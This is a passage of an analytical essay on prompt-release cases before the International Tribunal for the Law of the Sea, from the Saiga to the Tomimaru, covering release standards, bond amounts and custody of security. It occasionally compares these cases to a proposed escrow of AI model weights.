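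In its first judgment, *The M/V "SAIGA" Case* (1997), the Tribunal held that its findings of fact and law do not bind the detaining State's courts when they try the case. It treated the *Saiga*'s arrest as a fisheries matter and ordered Guinea to release the ship. Thirteen days later, a court in Conakry convicted the ship's master of smuggling, fraud and tax evasion, according to ITLOS's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 July 1999* (1999).

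Release and merits are harder to keep apart than this suggests. A State owes prompt release only for certain kinds of detention, so the judges have to ask why it detained the ship. In the *Saiga* case the Tribunal named three parts of the Convention that contain the duty:

- Article 73(2) covers ships arrested under a coastal State's fisheries laws in its exclusive economic zone.
- Article 220(6) and (7) covers ships detained over a discharge in the zone that causes or threatens major pollution damage.
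- Article 226(1)(c) counts "at least to a certain extent". It lets a State refuse to release a ship that would be an unreasonable threat to the marine environment, but the flag State may contest the refusal.

None of them mentions customs offences, and Guinea said that the *Saiga* was a smuggler.

### Fuel, fish and customs

The *Saiga* was a tanker that sold fuel to other ships at sea, a trade known as bunkering. On 27 October 1997 it supplied three fishing boats about 22 nautical miles off the Guinean island of Alcatraz. Guinean patrol boats arrested it the next morning, south of Guinea's exclusive economic zone. The customs authorities accused the master of importing and distributing fuel without permission.

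Both sides had to argue against their usual interests. Saint Vincent needed the arrest to count as fisheries enforcement, since otherwise Article 73 did not apply. Its lawyers argued that a coastal State could regulate bunkering to protect its fish. They said a small boat that refuels at sea can travel further and stay out longer, and so catch several times as much. Guinea, which might have welcomed such a power over its zone, replied that it had been enforcing customs law, which gave it no duty to release the ship promptly.

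The Tribunal found support for both views. Refuelling a fishing boat helps it to fish, and a 1989 South Pacific treaty against driftnets counted supplying fuel as part of driftnet fishing. Guinea's neighbour Guinea-Bissau required permission from its fishing ministry for operations connected with fishing. But the Convention's list of subjects that fisheries laws may cover does not include bunkering. Many States also had no rules on bunkering in their zones, which might mean that they regarded it as ordinary navigation, open to every ship.

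### "Arguable or sufficiently plausible"

Without choosing between these views, the judges asked only whether Saint Vincent's allegation was "arguable or sufficiently plausible", and held that it was. They set this low standard because they had to rule quickly and wanted to be restrained in addressing the merits, since another international court might later examine the same events in full. They also relied on the wording of Article 292, which refers to what the flag State *alleges*. The Tribunal added that it might reach a different conclusion if it heard the whole case.

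The Tribunal then applied the same test to Guinea's main defence, hot pursuit, which is a State's right to chase a foreign ship out of its waters and arrest it further out. The chase must begin while the ship is in the zone whose rules it has broken and continue without a break. For customs offences, Guinea relied on the contiguous zone, where a State may act against breaches of its customs laws. This zone extends at most 24 nautical miles from the coastal baselines, and the *Saiga* had probably been inside it when refuelling the boats.

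The dates contradicted the defence, which the judges called untenable even at first sight. According to the ship's log, the refuelling ended at 13.50 on 27 October. According to the Guinean officers' own report, their patrol boats first saw the tanker on radar at 4.00 the next morning, when it was certainly outside the contiguous zone.

The Tribunal still had to explain why it could treat the arrest as fisheries enforcement when Guinea said otherwise. It found some links to fishing in Guinean law. The 1994 fuel law made it an offence for licensed fishing boats to refuel from unauthorised sources, and the 1995 fishing code counted supplying fishing vessels as an operation connected with fishing. In their report, the officers also cited Article 40 of Guinea's Maritime Code, on the country's rights in its exclusive economic zone, and complained of a tanker's "illicit presence" there.

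The judges reasoned that if Guinea had been enforcing customs law, it had very arguably broken international law from the beginning, because its hot pursuit argument had failed and nothing else justified the arrest. If it had been protecting its fisheries, it could be assumed to believe it was using its rights under the Convention. The Tribunal held that it must choose the reading that does not imply a violation. It therefore treated the arrest as fisheries enforcement, which meant Guinea had a duty to release the ship.

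### The nine dissenters

All 21 judges agreed that the Tribunal had jurisdiction, but only 12 voted for release. The nine dissenters wrote four opinions, all objecting that the majority had interpreted the fisheries category too broadly in order to make the case fit. *A Prompt but Controversial Decision for Prompt Release*, a comment in a shipping law journal, praised the Tribunal's speed but called it unfortunate that its first case had ended in such a split.

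*Dissenting Opinion of Judges Park, Nelson, Chandrasekhara Rao, Vukas and Ndiaye* (1997) went through the charges and found that the fuel law, the Customs Code and the Penal Code all dealt with smuggling. Article 40 created no offence that a ship's master could commit, and the officers might have cited it only to show where the events took place. Neither party had relied on the fishing code. Saint Vincent's own lawyer had told the Tribunal that Guinea appeared to have no specific law on bunkering in its zone, so it was hard to see which fisheries law Guinea could have been enforcing.

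The Tribunal's President made a similar point about the officers in *Dissenting Opinion of President Mensah* (Mensah, 1997). Customs and naval officers had made the arrest without anyone from Guinea's fisheries ministry, even though the ministry had its own enforcement agents. Guinea also had an obvious motive for acting against smugglers. It told the Tribunal that customs duties on petroleum products brought in as much as 37% of its national revenue.

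The dissenters especially criticized the majority's wish to spare Guinea. Park and colleagues wrote that judges should not pose as "better custodians of Guinean interests than Guinea itself". Mensah found it ironic that the justification the majority offered Guinea was also the only basis for ruling against it. Anderson (1997) wrote in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Anderson* that the majority's approach did not spare Guinea a violation. Once the majority had placed the arrest under Article 73, it had to find that Guinea had broken that article by keeping the ship.

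They also objected to the test. The Tribunal's Rules require it to determine whether the flag State's allegation is "well-founded", which sounds like a higher standard than "plausible". The majority had taken the wording of its test from the *Ambatielos* case of 1953, in which the International Court of Justice had to decide whether a claim should go to arbitration. That court could accept a low standard of proof because arbitrators would examine the claim afterwards. Anderson replied that in a prompt release case nobody examines the allegation after the Tribunal. Wolfrum and Yamamoto (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Wolfrum and Judge Yamamoto*, wrote that the judgment is final and "the ship has to be released". They also feared that so low a threshold would in practice let the flag State decide how to classify the detaining State's laws.

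How much this matters depends on what the detaining State loses if the judges are wrong. If they order a ship's release by mistake, the State still holds the security. Anderson pointed out that the security is less reassuring in a smuggling case, because a State may imprison smugglers and releasing the accused could prevent the trial altogether. Model weights are harder still, because a user State that receives them on a merely plausible claim can keep a copy whatever a later court decides.

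### The majority's answer

The majority answered the dissenters in the judgment. On the wording of the Rules, it declared Saint Vincent's allegations "well founded for the purposes of these proceedings". On the classification of the laws, it held that it could not rely solely on the parties' labels, because prompt release is independent of the proceedings in the detaining State. There is also a good practical reason for this, which the majority did not state. If the detaining State's label were decisive, a State could keep a fishing boat by charging it with smuggling.

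Mensah would have dealt with that danger more narrowly, by letting the Tribunal look behind a State's reasons if they plainly conflicted with the facts or if there was clear evidence of bad faith. This seems the better rule, because it would catch a pretext without requiring judges to invent a legal basis for officers who had simply misunderstood their powers, as Guinea's officers seem to have done. On the evidence, the dissenters were right about why Guinea had arrested the ship.

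The Tribunal has since come closer to their approach. In the *Louisa* case of 2013, an ordinary lawsuit rather than a prompt release application, it rejected a claim under Article 73 because Spain had detained the ship over alleged offences involving cultural heritage and weapons.

A supplier of AI models could likewise label a commercial cutoff a security measure. An escrow agreement could make this harder by defining the release trigger as the loss of access itself and listing the few reasons that excuse it. The judges would then ask whether a listed reason applied and could ignore the supplier's label.

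### Detentions that the Convention forbids

Saint Vincent had a second argument in case Article 73 did not apply. It proposed that Article 292 should cover any detention that breaks international law, even if no provision of the Convention requires release against a bond. Otherwise, it said, a flag State could get a quick ruling when the Convention allowed the detention but not when the Convention forbade it, which would be strange.

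The narrow reading of Article 292 does produce an odd result, because it can leave the owner of an unlawfully detained ship with less protection than the owner of a lawfully arrested one. A State may arrest a trawler for illegal fishing but must release it on a reasonable bond, and on this reading the trawler's owner has a remedy within a month. Article 97 forbids every State except the flag State to detain a ship over a collision on the high seas. Because it forbids the detention outright, it contains no duty to release the ship against security, so the owner of a ship detained in breach of it must seek a remedy elsewhere.

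The majority had accepted the argument about Article 73 and left this one undecided. The dissenters had rejected the first argument, so they had to address this one. Park and colleagues relied on the text, which refers to the Convention's provisions "for the prompt release of the vessel or its crew" upon the posting of security. They also cited the drafting history. A leading commentary explains that the negotiators added the reference to make clear that the procedure did not apply to all detentions, such as those in territorial waters. When the United Nations secretariat examined the article's history in 1985, it gave Articles 73, 220 and 226 as examples of such provisions.

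Wolfrum and Yamamoto worried about how prompt release would affect the rest of the Convention. It interferes with national courts and is an exception to the limits that coastal States had obtained on binding settlement of disputes over their zones. If it covered most arrests of ships, it would also undermine the States' right to choose the court for their disputes. They added that the flag State could still help the owner of an unlawfully detained ship by starting an ordinary case and asking for provisional measures, which the Tribunal can order about as quickly and without any bond. *Twenty Years of Prompt Release of Vessels*, a later study, describes a recent trend towards such requests.

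The narrow reading fits the words better and helps keep the procedure fast. Under the wide reading, the judges would have to decide within a month whether the detention was unlawful, a question Article 292 leaves to others. They would then have to either make the owner post a bond for a ship the State had no right to hold, or order release without a bond, which the article does not provide for. The Tribunal has never settled the dispute, because all its later prompt release judgments concerned fisheries arrests. The drafters of an escrow agreement could avoid the problem by making the release trigger also cover a supplier who cuts off access with no legal excuse.

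### The full case, eighteen months later

Unusually, the same court later examined the merits of the *Saiga* case. Saint Vincent began an arbitration against Guinea on 22 December 1997, and in February 1998 the two States agreed to move it to the Tribunal. ITLOS's *The M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2) Case* (1999) gives the outcome, which the table shows beside the ruling on release.

| | Prompt release, 1997 | Merits, 1999 |
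|---|---|---|
| From filing to judgment | 21 days | 556 days |
| Hearing | 2 sittings on two days | 18 sittings in two weeks |
| Witnesses | 2 | 7 |
| Customs law in the exclusive economic zone | Not decided | Guinea had no right to apply it to the *Saiga* there |
| Hot pursuit | Untenable at first sight | Unlawful |
| Force used in the arrest | Not decided | Excessive |
| Whether coastal States may regulate bunkering | Not decided | Not decided |
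| Vote on the main issue | 12 to 9 | 18 to 2 |
| Remedy | Release against security | US$2,123,357 plus interest |

Guinea had applied its customs laws within a "customs radius" of 250 kilometres from the coast. The Tribunal held that the Convention does not let a State apply customs laws in its exclusive economic zone, except on artificial islands and similar structures. Guinea argued that it was protecting its public interest and had acted out of necessity. The Tribunal rejected the first argument because it would let a State ban any activity that cost it money. It rejected the second because Guinea had not shown that its essential interests were in grave and imminent danger, and extending its customs laws out to sea was not the only way to protect its tax revenue. Guinea had therefore acted unlawfully in arresting the ship, prosecuting its master and confiscating its cargo. The 1997 ruling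 had left the national courts free to decide the case, but the Tribunal now found that the conviction itself broke the Convention.

After the longer examination, the Tribunal reached the same conclusion on hot pursuit as in its quick ruling, with more reasons for it. Guinea had interrupted any pursuit by recalling one of its patrol boats, and it could not show that its officers had given the required signals before the chase. In 1997, the dates in the log and the officers' report had been enough. A fast court can safely reject a defence that a party's own documents contradict. The Tribunal would have had much more trouble ruling quickly on the signals, because witnesses from the two sides disagreed about them.

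Other facts mattered only in the longer case. In 1997 the ship's second officer testified under oath that bullet fragments had hit his arm, according to ITLOS's *Hearings Concluded in the M/V "SAIGA" Case* (1997), but this did not affect the reasoning about release. In 1999 the Tribunal held that Guinea had endangered life by firing live ammunition at a slow, heavily loaded tanker without proper warning, and by shooting indiscriminately after boarding.

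Most of the compensation was for property. The Tribunal awarded US$875,256 for the fuel that Guinea had unloaded, US$650,250 for lost charter income, US$256,892 for costs during the detention and US$202,764 for damage to the ship. The master, crew and others on board were to receive US$138,195 in all for their detention, injuries and medical bills. Saint Vincent got nothing for its officials' time or for the registration fees it said it had lost.

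Of the nine judges who voted against release in 1997, seven voted in 1999 that the arrest was illegal, Ndiaye voted the other way, and Yamamoto did not sit. The seven were consistent, because in 1997 they had objected to the use of Article 292 and had expressly left open whether the arrest was legal. Vukas (1999) noted in a separate opinion that Guinea in the end relied only on a claimed right to enforce customs law in its exclusive economic zone. If the dissenters had prevailed in 1997, the *Saiga* would have been denied prompt release because Guinea had arrested it under a power that Guinea did not have.

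## The security: how much, who holds it and when it is paid

The Tribunal can release a ship on a merely plausible claim because the security takes the ship's place. If the sum is large enough, the detaining State loses little from a mistaken release.

French courts divide the security for bail into two parts, as ITLOS's *The "Camouco" Case* (2000) sets out. One part guarantees that the accused will appear in court and obey the judgment, and the State keeps it if they do not. The other part covers compensation and fines. The court refunds any surplus after a conviction, and normally the whole sum after an acquittal.

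The owner also has to be able to raise the money. A State that demanded ten times the value of a ship could keep it indefinitely while claiming to offer its release. To prevent this, the Convention requires the bond to be reasonable, but it does not define "reasonable".

### How the judges test a bond

In the *Saiga* case of 1997, the Tribunal held that reasonableness covers the amount, nature and form of the security, and that the overall balance of the three must be reasonable. A State can therefore break the rule with a moderate sum if it insists on an unreasonable form of payment. Three years later, in the *Camouco* case, the judges listed the factors they would consider:

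- the gravity of the alleged offences;
- the penalties that the detaining State's law allows or its courts have imposed;
- the value of the ship and of any cargo seized;
- the amount and form of the bond that the detaining State has demanded.

ITLOS's *"Monte Confurco" (Judgment)* adds that this list is incomplete and that the Tribunal did not intend to set "rigid rules" about how much each factor counts. The Tribunal is guided by the balance between the flag State's interest in release and the detaining State's interest in prosecution. It treats the detaining State's laws and court decisions as relevant facts. It is not formally hearing an appeal, but its ruling can have much the same effect for the owner, including cutting the bond by more than half.

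In the *Volga* case of 2002, the Tribunal said it could judge the gravity of an offence by the penalties, which makes those two factors largely one. It is also circular to use the amount of a bond as evidence of whether that amount is reasonable. The judges may have included this factor out of respect for the national court, but they have never let it decide a case.

### From 20 million francs to 8 million

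The French maritime authorities in Réunion asked for a bond of at least 15 million francs plus costs for the *Camouco*. The local court set it at 20 million, equal to the authorities' estimate of the ship's value, and required cash, a certified cheque or a bank draft. When the owner asked for a reduction, the court replied that it did not have to explain how it had set the amount.

Panama first asked the Tribunal to release the ship without a bond or, failing that, for no more than 100,000 francs. By the end of the hearing it was proposing 950,000, which was 1.3 million minus 350,000 for the fish that France had seized. France defended its 20 million franc bond by pointing to the possible fines, which together could exceed that amount. The master faced up to 5 million francs, and French law allowed a fine of up to five times as much against the company that owned the ship.

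The judges noted that France had not charged the company. They also compared the evidence on the ship's value. Panama's expert put the cost of replacing the *Camouco* at 3,717,571 francs, and France did not challenge this testimony. France gave no evidence for its own figure of 20 million. The Tribunal added that the ship's value need not determine the amount of the bond. It found the bond unreasonable and set a new one of 8 million francs.

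The Tribunal did not show how it reached that number. The maximum fine for the master plus the Panamanian expert's valuation of the ship comes to about 8.7 million, so the judges may have started there and rounded down. They may equally have picked a figure that most of them could accept. The vote on the amount was 15 to 6, although 19 judges had voted for release. Kolodkin, Wolfrum, Treves and Ndiaye wanted the ship freed but opposed the sum. Anderson and Vukas voted against both the release and the amount, and Anderson wrote that the Convention also protects the conservation of fish and the effective enforcement of fisheries laws.

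### The *Monte Confurco*'s 158 tonnes of fish

Later that year the same local court demanded 56.4 million francs to release the *Monte Confurco*, a fishing vessel from the Seychelles. A French frigate had found it in the exclusive economic zone around the Kerguelen Islands with 158 tonnes of frozen toothfish on board. The Seychelles admitted that the master had not announced the ship's entry into the zone, and blamed a broken fax machine. France answered that the ship also had a radio-telephone and a satellite telephone.

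The size of the bond depended mainly on where the fish had been caught. French law set a fine of 1 million francs for fishing without permission, plus 500,000 for every tonne above two. The Seychelles assumed an illegal catch of at most 4 tonnes and proposed a bond of 2.2 million. The French court presumed that the whole catch was illegal, but seems to have based the likely fine on half of it, or 79 tonnes, which gives 39.5 million francs. That fine and the ship, which the court valued at 15 million, account for nearly all of the bond it demanded.

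A scientist called by France testified that the water where the master claimed to have fished was 3,000 to 4,000 metres deep, too deep to catch toothfish with long lines. The Seychelles replied that most of the scientist's experience came from trawlers, and that Spanish crews fished at 2,500 to 2,700 metres. The Tribunal acknowledged the testimony but found too little information to assume that all or a substantial part of the catch came from French waters.

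The judges could not set the security without touching on the merits of the case. They held that they could examine the facts as far as necessary to assess the security, within the limits of a fast procedure. This weakens the separation between ruling on release and ruling on guilt. If the penalty rises with the amount of illegal fish, a court that refuses to estimate that amount has no good basis for setting the security.

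The Tribunal set the total at 18 million francs, again without showing a calculation. It counted the catch, which France already held and both sides valued at 9 million, as half of the security. The owner had to provide a bank guarantee for the other 9 million, which France could use only if the value of the fish did not cover the final penalties. The Tribunal accepted the Seychelles' valuation of the ship at US$345,680 (roughly 2.6 million francs), partly because it matched the price at a sale in 1999. The guarantee alone was therefore more than three times the ship's value.

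Counting the catch as security was questionable. If the fish was illegal, the owner was offering France something it could already confiscate under French law. If the fish was legal, France was holding 9 million francs that belonged to the owner. Three judges voted against the arrangement. One of them, Anderson, also defended the original bond in *"Monte Confurco" (Diss. Op. Anderson)* because it followed from the charge and the fines available, and the Convention does not limit the size of fines.

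### Australia's conditions for the *Volga*

The Australian navy arrested the *Volga*, a Russian long-line fishing vessel, on 7 February 2002. It was a few hundred metres outside Australia's exclusive economic zone around Heard Island and the McDonald Islands, in the far south of the Indian Ocean. ITLOS's *The "Volga" Case* (2002) records that Australia sold its catch, 131 tonnes of toothfish and some bait, for AU$1,932,579 and held the proceeds in trust. When the owner asked what it would take to free the ship, the fisheries authority demanded AU$3,332,500, made up of three parts:

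| Purpose | Demanded | Tribunal's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the ship, fuel, lubricants and fishing equipment | AU$1,920,000 | Accepted in full |
| Possible fines against members of the crew | AU$412,500 | No longer useful, because a court had let them leave on bail |
| Good behaviour until the end of the legal proceedings | AU$1,000,000 | Not a security under Article 73 |

Australia also wanted the ship to carry a vessel monitoring system, which reports its position, so that the authorities could see if it went back to poaching, and it wanted the owner to reveal who ultimately controlled the company. In its letter to the owner, the fisheries authority also asked for the names of the directors, managers, insurers and financiers. Australia argued that it was entitled to know who it was dealing with in such a large transaction. The owner rejected the conditions and offered AU$500,000.

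The second part of the demand became moot during the case. Three Spanish officers were awaiting trial, and the prosecution had persuaded an Australian judge to raise their bail from AU$75,000 to AU$275,000 each. On 16 December 2002, three days after the Tribunal's hearing, an appeal court reduced it to AU$95,000 for one officer and AU$75,000 for each of the other two, and allowed all three to go home. The Tribunal saw no practical purpose in setting another bond for them.

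Russia argued that Article 73 allows only financial conditions, and the Tribunal agreed. The article uses the phrase "bond or other security", but related provisions, including Article 292, refer to *financial* security, and the judges read them together. They also noted that where the Convention allows other conditions, it does so expressly. Under Article 226, for example, a State may release a polluting ship on condition that it goes to the nearest suitable repair yard. The judges held that non-financial conditions would defeat the purpose of prompt release, which is to free ships against a security that a court can assess in financial terms.

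This reasoning ruled out the tracking device and the ownership details, but not the million dollars for good behaviour, which was plainly money. The Tribunal rejected that deposit because it was meant to prevent future offences, while Article 73 deals with offences that a ship has allegedly already committed. The judges held that a coastal State could not make a ship's release depend on such requirements, but did not decide whether it could impose them under its other powers over its zone.

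Russia wanted the proceeds from the catch to count as security, as they had in the *Monte Confurco* case. Australia's counsel compared this to letting a burglar offer the stolen goods as bail. The Tribunal rejected Russia's argument. It held that the proceeds guaranteed Australia's possible claim to the catch and had no bearing on the bond for the ship, which it set at AU$1,920,000 by 19 votes to 2.

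### The case for treating the bond as bail

The two dissenters were Anderson and Ivan Shearer, an Australian professor whom Australia had chosen as an additional judge for the case. Anderson approved of the amount set for the ship but thought the majority had misunderstood the word "bond". The word came from an American proposal, and in American criminal procedure a bond is a form of bail. Courts often attach conditions to bail, such as surrendering a passport, and Anderson thought the Convention would have needed clear words to forbid such conditions. The negotiators wrote special rules for dangerous tankers because these were an obvious problem in the 1970s, while fishing vessels under flags of convenience were a much smaller problem then.

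The evidence about the *Volga* made a return to poaching seem likely. An Australian patrol vessel had warned the ship on 5 January 2002 not to enter the zone. Shearer (2002), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Shearer*, recounts that investigators recovered deleted fishing records from the ship's computer, and that these records placed its lines deep inside the zone a week or two after the warning. A message sent from Jakarta on 28 January told the crew that their fishing ground seemed safe until 7 or 8 February. Russia contested none of this, and Shearer thought the Tribunal should accept uncontested facts when judging a bond.

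Both dissenters wanted to deter further offences. Anderson noted that the *Volga* had been working with a fleet that might still be in the area, and that the *Camouco* had gone back to illegal fishing in the Antarctic after its release. Shearer compared the tracking device to a ban on drinking for someone on bail for an alcohol-related crime. He also argued that the balance struck in the 1970s and early 1980s was out of date, because privately owned fleets were now making large profits from illegal fishing and their frequent changes of name and flag made them hard for any State to control.

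The majority had the better reading of the treaty. Article 292 refers expressly to financial security, and a court can decide in a month what a ship is worth far more easily than it can supervise a tracking device. If a State could also charge for offences a ship might commit later, it would be hard to limit the charge. But the dissenters were right about the incentives. According to Shearer, the *Volga* could carry 275.6 tonnes of catch. At the price Australia obtained, a full hold of toothfish would have been worth about AU$4 million, twice the bond for the ship, so an owner could lose the whole security and still make a profit on the next voyage.

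The gap would matter more for model weights. A supplier would probably want to limit where the released model runs, who may use it and whether anyone may copy it, and it could not express these limits as a sum of money. The Tribunal's reasoning about the repair yard suggests that the parties to an escrow agreement should write such conditions into it if they want the judges to be able to impose them.

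### Six sums and no formula

The Tribunal has set a security in all six cases in which it ordered release. Two detaining States had not asked for one before the case began. ITLOS's *"M/V Saiga" (Judgment of 4 December 1997)* (1997) notes that Guinea refused to discuss a bond. The Tribunal set the security at US$400,000 plus the tanker's gasoil, which Guinea had already unloaded.

In the other case, Guinea-Bissau had fined the owner and captain of the *Juno Trader*, a refrigerated cargo ship, a total of €184,168 and declared its cargo of fish forfeited. ITLOS's *"Juno Trader" (Judgment)* (2004) reports that the owner's insurer offered €50,000 for the ship's release and Guinea-Bissau did not respond. Guinea-Bissau explained that the offer was too low only once the case was before the Tribunal. It asked for at least €1,227,214, according to IILJ's *Juno Trader Case extracts from Judgment* (2016).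 The Tribunal held Guinea-Bissau's silence against it, because the owner could not have known that the State considered the offer unreasonable, and set the bond at €300,000, according to ITLOS's *Judgment Delivered in the "Juno Trader" Case* (2004).

The *Hoshinmaru* case differed because the Japanese ship had a licence. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, Russia alleged that about 20 tonnes of sockeye salmon had been recorded as cheaper chum salmon. Russia demanded security of 22 million roubles, about US$862,000 at the time. ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Judgment in Case No 14* (2007) reports that the Tribunal ordered the ship's release for 10 million roubles.

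| Ship | Detaining State's demand | Tribunal's order | Order as a share of the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Saiga* (1997) | None | US$400,000 plus the gasoil | – |
| *Camouco* (2000) | 20 million French francs | 8 million French francs | 40% |
| *Monte Confurco* (2000) | 56.4 million French francs | 18 million French francs, half of it the catch | 32% |
| *Volga* (2002) | AU$3,332,500 | AU$1,920,000 | 58% |
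| *Juno Trader* (2004) | At least €1,227,214, first requested during the case | €300,000 | 24% |
| *Hoshinmaru* (2007) | 22 million roubles | 10 million roubles | 45% |

An obvious criticism is that the result is hard to predict when the factors have no fixed weights. The *Camouco*, *Monte Confurco* and *Volga* are a fair test because all three were longliners accused of poaching toothfish in the far south of the Indian Ocean. On the valuations that the Tribunal preferred, the security was about twice the ship's value for the *Camouco*, seven times for the *Monte Confurco* and equal to it for the *Volga*. The seized catch was a minor consideration for the *Camouco*, made up half of the security for the *Monte Confurco* and was irrelevant to the bond for the *Volga*.

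Some of this variation has good reasons. French fines rose with the tonnage of illegal fish, so the *Monte Confurco*'s large catch exposed its master to a much higher penalty. In the *Volga* case, separate bail already covered the officers' fines. But even a lawyer who knew the French rules in December 2000 could hardly have predicted the 18 million francs set for the *Monte Confurco*. The judgment would not have helped much with the next case either, because the judges did not show how they reached the total. In the *Camouco* case, the judges disagreed on the sum after hearing the same evidence.

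The direction of the result is easier to predict than the amount. The Tribunal has never accepted a detaining State's figure, and it did not accept the ship's side's figure in the four cases where that is recorded. Its orders were about four to eight times what the owner or flag State offered. It is also sceptical of valuations without evidence and of fines against people who have not been charged. This record should discourage the most extreme demands, but two governments could not use it to settle on a figure. On past experience, a demand for 10 million could lead to an order for anything from 2.4 to 5.8 million.

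If judges regularly choose a figure between the two proposals, each side also has a reason to exaggerate. The 100,000 francs Panama proposed and the 20 million France proposed look like opening bids, but six cases are too few to show that either side in any of them exaggerated for this reason.

Model weights would be harder to price than fishing boats because suppliers of closed models rarely sell the weights. In the *Monte Confurco* case, the judges could check the expert's estimate against an actual sale. With weights there would be little to compare an estimate with, so a supplier could claim almost any loss. The parties to an escrow agreement could avoid much of the argument by fixing the amount of the security, or a formula for it, when they sign.

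### The bank guarantee

Since the *Camouco* case, the Tribunal has preferred a bank guarantee to cash. The bank promises to pay if certain conditions are met, so the owner does not have to hand over the whole sum while the case continues. In the *Monte Confurco* case, the Tribunal found France's demand for cash or a certified cheque unreasonable because the *Camouco*'s guarantee had caused no difficulty. For the *Volga*, it required a guarantee from a bank in Australia, or from one with suitable arrangements with an Australian bank, which made it easier for Australia to collect.

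The *Camouco* judgment required the bank guarantee to state that it was issued in return for the release of the ship and its master, and in relation to the incidents of 28 September 1999. The bank also had to promise to pay France whatever amount a final French judgment or an agreement between the parties set, up to 8 million francs. It had to pay promptly once France sent a written demand with a certified copy of that judgment or agreement.

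The State cannot use the money for a later offence or an unrelated debt, because the guarantee covers only particular incidents, and it cannot collect until the judgment is final and no appeal is pending. The owner's main remaining risk is an unfair trial, because the bank pays on the judgment of the detaining State's own court. That can happen, since the Tribunal later found that Guinea had acted unlawfully in prosecuting the *Saiga*'s master. If the trial is unfair, the guarantee limits the owner's loss only by capping the amount.

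### The Registrar as custodian

Panama wanted the Tribunal to hold the *Camouco*'s guarantee and pass it to France in exchange for the ship. The judges refused because the Rules at the time required the owner's side to post the security with the detaining State unless both parties agreed otherwise, and France had not agreed. A flag State that distrusted the detaining State could therefore get a neutral custodian only if the detaining State consented.

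The Tribunal removed this obstacle on 17 March 2009. Under the amended rule, reproduced in ITLOS's *Rules of the Tribunal Amended* (2009), the judges decide whether the security goes to the Registrar or to the detaining State, unless the parties agree otherwise. The stated aim was to make the Tribunal's decisions easier to carry out. International Law Observer's comment on the change, *ITLOS amends it rules on prompt release proceedings*, pointed out that the Convention does not expressly give the Tribunal a role in holding security. It suggested that an impartial holder might make shipowners more willing to put up large sums, and raised the possibility that some flag States would bring cases just to have the security held impartially.

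On the same day the Tribunal issued ITLOS's *Guidelines Concerning the Posting of a Bond or Other Financial Security* (2009), which describe how the Registrar should handle the money. They permit three forms of security: a bank transfer, a bank guarantee, or a letter of undertaking from a Protection and Indemnity Club, which is a mutual insurer owned by shipowners. The *Juno Trader*'s insurer had offered Guinea-Bissau a letter of this last kind. The security must

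- name the ship, its port of registration, the person who requested the security, the authority that may collect it and the guarantor;
- state that it is given in return for the release that the Tribunal ordered;
- give the maximum amount payable;
- make payment depend on a final decision by the competent authority of the detaining State.

The process then runs as follows.

1. The flag State, or someone whom it has authorised in writing, sends the security to the Registrar and promises to reimburse the Tribunal's costs.
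2. The Registrar returns a guarantee or letter that lacks a required term so that the sender can correct it. Once the security arrives, the Registrar notifies the detaining State at once. Cash goes into a special account that earns interest.
3. When the national case is over, the detaining State sends a signed written demand with a certified copy of the final judgment, award or decision.
4. If the security is cash, the Registrar promptly pays the State as much as it needs to satisfy that decision. If it is a guarantee or a club's letter, the Registrar sends the State the document with a statement of the amount due, and the State collects from the bank or insurer.
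5. The Registrar returns any surplus cash to the person who requested the security, usually the owner or operator of the ship.

The Registrar's task is almost entirely clerical. The Guidelines do not let the Registrar review whether the national court was right, or withhold money because the owner complains about the trial. This keeps the Registrar out of the dispute and makes it easier for the detaining State to trust the Registrar with the money. The Guidelines also set no deadline for the State to finish its case, so an owner who has deposited cash could wait years to get it back.

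The arrangement helps most when the security is cash, because a State that has an owner's money may be slow to refund it. A bank guarantee that pays only on a certified final judgment protects the owner fairly well even when the State holds it. Since the Tribunal normally orders a guarantee, the practical gain from the 2009 change may be modest.

The Tribunal has not yet used its new power, because it has given no prompt release judgment since 2007.

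Depositing the security with the Tribunal's Registrar is the closest thing to escrow in the law of prompt release, but the Registrar holds only the money. The ship stays with the detaining State until that State obeys the order. In a weight escrow, the neutral custodian would hold the weights themselves and could release them without the supplier's help. The custodian could also hold the user State's security and pay it out on a certified final decision, as the Registrar would. The supplier would then have a fund to claim against if the release turned out to be wrong, although the money could not undo any copying.

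## When the ship is confiscated or moved before the ruling

A bank guarantee can replace a detained ship only while the detaining State can still return it. Article 292 does not require that State to keep the ship in port or leave its ownership unchanged while a case is pending. Two flag States have lost their chance of release for this reason. Russian courts had confiscated the Japanese fishing vessel *Tomimaru* before Japan applied for its release, and Equatorial Guinea sent the tanker *Heroic Idun* to Nigeria the day after the Marshall Islands applied. A French court had also confiscated the *Grand Prince*, but the Tribunal dismissed that case over the ship's flag and did not rule on the confiscation.

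### The *Hoshinmaru* and the *Tomimaru*

Japan applied for the release of two ships on 6 July 2007 and received both judgments on 6 August. Russia had licensed each ship to fish in its exclusive economic zone and then arrested it for breaking the rules there.

| | *Hoshinmaru* | *Tomimaru* |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 1 June 2007 | 31 October 2006 |
| Alleged offence | Recording sockeye salmon as cheaper chum salmon | Carrying at least 30 tonnes of halibut, cod and other fish under a licence for pollack and herring |
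| Confiscation | None | City court, 28 December 2006; upheld on appeal, 24 January 2007 |
| Days from arrest to application | 35 | 248 |
| Event while the case was pending | Russia set a bond | Russia's Supreme Court rejected the owner's last complaint |
| Judgment | Order to release | Nothing left to decide |

Russia had not set a bond for the *Hoshinmaru* when Japan applied to the Tribunal for the ship's release. It then set one and argued that the Tribunal had nothing left to decide. Japan's counsel replied that it would be absurd to make an applicant withdraw and start again because the other side had set an unreasonable bond (Cogliati-Bantz, 2009). The judges agreed that there was still a dispute, set a lower bond and ordered the ship's release. The owner paid on 15 August, and Russia released the ship and crew the next day.

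In ITLOS's *The “Tomimaru” Case (Japan v. Russian Federation)* (2007), Russia argued that it now owned the confiscated ship. The judgment says that a change of ownership through confiscation does not automatically change a ship's flag. If it did, a detaining State could eliminate the only possible applicant, the flag State, by confiscating the ship.

Japan lost instead because the confiscation had become final. Detention is provisional and lasts only until the national courts decide what should happen to the ship. Once they have finally decided to confiscate it, the detention is no longer provisional. The Tribunal held that an order to release the *Tomimaru* would contradict the Russian courts' decision and intrude on powers that Article 292 leaves to them. The confiscation became final only during the case, when Russia's Supreme Court ruled on 26 July, three days after the hearing ended.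 Japan then stopped arguing that the owner could still get the ship back in Russia.

The judges could see that this reasoning might encourage States to confiscate quickly. Article 73 does not mention confiscation, but many countries' fisheries laws provide for it, and the Tribunal accepted the practice within limits:

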